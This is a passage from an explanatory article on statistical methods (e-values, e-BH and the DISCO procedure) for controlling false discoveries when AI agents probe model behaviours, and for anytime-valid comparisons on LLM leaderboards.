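- Word Count: for which dishes does a model write longer recipes in French than in English?
- Hedging: on which topics does a model answer without hedging words?
- Cats: when does an image generator favor certain coat colors?
- Handedness: when does it mostly draw right-handed people?
- Symmetry: for which patterns can it complete a mirror image reliably?

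On Word Count, the agent was Gemini-3.5-Flash, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the target was Gemini-3.5-Flash. On Hedging, Gemini-3.5-Flash investigated GPT-4o-mini. For the three image tasks, Gemini-3.8-Flash investigated Gemini-3.1-flash-image. Each search had between 400 and 900 queries.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviors, so Madras and colleagues tested each reported behavior again with 100 new queries. They counted a behavior as a true discovery if its new p-value was at most 0.05. They estimated the FDR with Storey's method, which here means doubling the share of new p-values above 0.5.

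They then added e-BH to each search method. The agent spent half of its queries looking for hypotheses and the other half testing them on fresh outputs. Boosted e-BH at a target level of 0.10 selected the final list. The estimated FDRs were:

| Search method | Text | Text, with e-BH | Images | Images, with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the target about itself | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Spread queries evenly over fixed categories | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
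| Use fewer categories and repeat each query | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Look for edge cases, adapting to past answers | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Keep a research log and adapt to it | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

On the text tasks, e-BH kept the rates far below 0.10, which suggests it was stricter than necessary. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes this as usual for e-BH in practice. On the image tasks, one method exceeded the target level. The proof rules that out if the e-values are valid, so either the estimates are off or some e-values were not valid. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too loosely worded to verify properly.

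The average number of true discoveries fell by 36 percent. For the research-log method, for example, it fell from 4.0 to 3.0 per search on text and from 3.5 to 2.4 on images. Part of this loss comes from giving up half of the search queries, which any valid test on fresh data would require. Another part may have been avoidable. Each hypothesis had its own fresh queries, and the target's answers did not depend on earlier ones, so the p-values should have been close to independent. In that case BH would also have been valid, with much looser limits.

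### How DISCO adapts to the number of hypotheses

The limits in e-BH depend on m, the number of hypotheses tested, and an agent that chooses its next step from past results does not know that number in advance. With 900 queries in batches of 30, it could test at most 30 hypotheses, so setting m to 30 is the safe choice. But if it returns several times to promising hypotheses and tests only 12, each e-value has to be 2.5 times as large to meet its limit as it would if m were 12.

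The agent cannot simply set m to the final number of hypotheses tested, because that number may depend on the e-values. Suppose that every null hypothesis is true and q is 0.10. The first e-value is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If it is 10, the agent stops, and with m at 1 an e-value of 10 is enough for a discovery. If it is 0, the agent tests nine more hypotheses, each with a 1 percent chance of an e-value of 100 and otherwise 0. With m at 10, one e-value of 100 is enough for a discovery. All ten e-values have an expected value of 1, but if they are independent, the FDR is about 18 percent, because the agent stops with a low m exactly when the first e-value is high by chance.

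DISCO limits how much the e-values can influence the count:

1. A selector, which is itself an AI model, either proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. For a new hypothesis, the agent fixes the statistical test and the null hypothesis before it generates any queries.
3. The agent runs a batch of fresh queries, converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the hypothesis's earlier e-values.
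4. The selector learns only whether the product is weak (below 0.99), moderate, or strong (50 or more). It never receives the target's answers.
5. The agent stops testing a hypothesis when the product is weak or strong, or after three batches.
6. When the queries run out, e-BH uses the number of hypotheses actually tested, at an adjusted target level.

Since the selector knows only the category, the exact e-value within a category cannot affect how many other hypotheses it tries. This repairs the proof for true null hypotheses that stay below 50. For the rest, DISCO relies on their being rare. The FDR is at most

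q × A + M × H

where A is the average e-value of a true null hypothesis that has stayed below the upper limit, M is the largest possible number of hypotheses, and H is the chance that a true null hypothesis reaches the limit. Simulation supplies A and H. With q at 0.05, M at 30, κ at 0.2 and an upper limit of 50, the bound is 0.12. With κ at 0.5 and an upper limit of 200, it is 0.052, so the settings matter a good deal.

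In the experiments, Madras and colleagues used a bound calculated after each search, which is often tighter. It holds the FDR at 0.10 provided that no true null hypothesis reached 50. The chance that one did was about 3 percent on average, so the overall guarantee is closer to 0.13.

DISCO also assumes that the p-values of true null hypotheses have a known distribution, and that the target's answer depends only on the current query. A fixed model without memory meets the second condition, but a service that stores earlier conversations may not.

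### What the adaptive search gained

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with two other adaptive searches. One used e-BH with m fixed at its maximum. The other simply reported any hypothesis whose e-value reached 10, with no control of the FDR. The average numbers of verified discoveries per search were:

| Method | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| e-BH with m fixed at its maximum | 4.4 | 4.1 |
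| Report every e-value of at least 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

DISCO found about 60 to 70 percent more behaviors than the fixed version, though on Symmetry both found only about one per search. Withholding the answers from the selector did not appear to hurt performance. A variant that gave the selector full information, in exchange for a weaker guarantee, made 5.3 verified discoveries on text, compared with 8.9 for the restricted version.

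In the third row, a much simpler rule did about as well as DISCO. The estimated FDR was at most 0.01 for all three methods. The simple rule is safe as long as most of the agent's hypotheses are true, but a false one has up to a 10 percent chance of reaching 10. If only 5 of 100 hypotheses described real behaviors, nine or ten false ones could end up on the list with them. In simulations where real patterns were rare, the simple rule exceeded its target FDR and DISCO did not.

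The exact cutoff mattered little on these tasks. Lowering DISCO's target level from 0.10 to 0.025 reduced the verified discoveries from 7.1 to 6.6 on text and from 6.9 to 6.7 on images. A greater worry is that the same agent wrote the queries for both the search and the verification. If it misunderstood a hypothesis in the same way both times, a false discovery could pass.

### Checking a leaderboard while it grows

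Leaderboard operators also look at results before all the data have been collected. In the ERCIM News collection, Peter Grünwald describes a trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1. Encouraged, the researchers add 30 patients and recalculate the p-value from all 80. The new number is not a valid p-value, because the researchers would have stopped and announced the first result if it had been below 0.05. The second calculation therefore gives them another chance of a false positive. If they use a threshold of 0.05 both times, the false positive rate is about 8 percent.

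Repeated checks make false claims more likely. In a simulation from *Rank Confidence Sequences*, by Khosravi and Huo, six equally good models answer 2,000 questions while an analyst checks the ranking 200 times. At each check the analyst applies Holm's correction, which adjusts for the number of pairs but not for the number of checks. At least one check produced a false claim in 30 percent of runs with McNemar's exact test and in 51 percent with an approximate test. With a single planned check, both rates were below 4 percent.

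Khosravi and Huo's paper and another from September 2026 solve this with e-values that an analyst can update after every new result. For each pair of models, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a fixed fraction λ of it on model A beating model B at the next question. After each question, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

1 + λ × (A's score − B's score)

If A is no better than B, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. Jean Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to 1 in 20. The result is therefore anytime-valid, meaning the analyst can look after every question and stop whenever they like.

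Suppose λ is 0.25, and A alone is right on 60 questions and B alone on 40. The gambler has 1.25⁶⁰ × 0.75⁴⁰, or about 6.6 dollars, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.15. An ordinary one-sided McNemar test would give 0.03. The gambler's p-value is larger because the method allows us to look at the results at any time. With twice as many disagreements in the same proportion, the gambler would have 43 dollars. In practice, the method averages five gamblers with different values of λ, because the best bet depends on the unknown gap between A and B.

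To correct for comparing many pairs, the method considers every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each ordering, it averages the winnings from the bets that should fail if that ordering is right, and it discards the ordering once the average reaches 20. An average of e-values is itself an e-value however the e-values depend on one another, for the same reason that e-BH needs no assumption about dependence. The method reports that A is better than B when every remaining ordering ranks A above B. Eight models have 545,835 orderings, so larger leaderboards need a shortcut.

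In the simulation with six equal models, this method made a false claim in 1.6 percent of runs. Khosravi and Huo also applied it to 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, the method had confirmed half of the true differences among the top 20 models, but on ARC-Challenge, a much smaller test of science questions, it had confirmed almost none. The method could stop testing each model once it was clear whether that model belonged in the top three. Settling this for all 395 models took 6.2 percent of the full MMLU evaluation. If an analyst plans a single early look, the ordinary methods still confirm more differences.

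### Repeated runs of the same benchmark

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a leaderboard that grows through complete reruns of one benchmark. Models' answers vary from run to run, so their ranking can change too. When ten open models were tested on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking based on all 20 runs in 9 cases, and only the same three closely matched models changed places.

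Their method lets an analyst group related items, such as the turns of one conversation, into blocks, with the bet on each block proportional to the block's size. The bets are proportional because the null hypothesis is only that A is no better than B on average over the benchmark. A could still be much better on some blocks, and a gambler who bet more heavily on those would make money even if the null hypothesis were true.

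After two runs of GSM8K, the method had confirmed 41 of the 45 differences. The closest competitor with the same guarantee needed six runs. After 20 runs, the three closely matched models remained unresolved. An analyst can also require a minimum gap. When Gao and colleagues set it at one percentage point, the top model's 0.7-point lead over the second no longer counted.

The guarantee requires independent runs, and Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds do not ensure independence if the runs share a cache or an evaluator. They also limit their claims to the benchmark's own questions. Khosravi and Huo's method can also cover new questions if the benchmark's questions are a random sample from a larger pool.

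Both methods control the family-wise error rate. An analyst who wants to map the differences instead of naming a winner could apply e-BH to the same e-values. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, e-BH controls the FDR of the list whenever the analyst stops, even if the decision to stop depended on the results. It can also be much less strict. Comparing ten models gives 90 directional claims, two for each pair. If half of the e-values are large and the other half are near zero, then at a level of 0.05 the Holm-type rule that Gao and colleagues use would require an e-value of about 920 for each claim, and e-BH would require 40.

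Neither paper's method covers models that join the leaderboard later, which is how most public leaderboards grow. Madras and colleagues mention that an online version of e-BH, which tests hypotheses as they arrive, could address this. The analyst gives each future hypothesis a weight in advance, and the weights add up to 1. A smaller weight requires a larger e-value, so reserving weight for hundreds of future models makes every claim about the current ones harder to establish.
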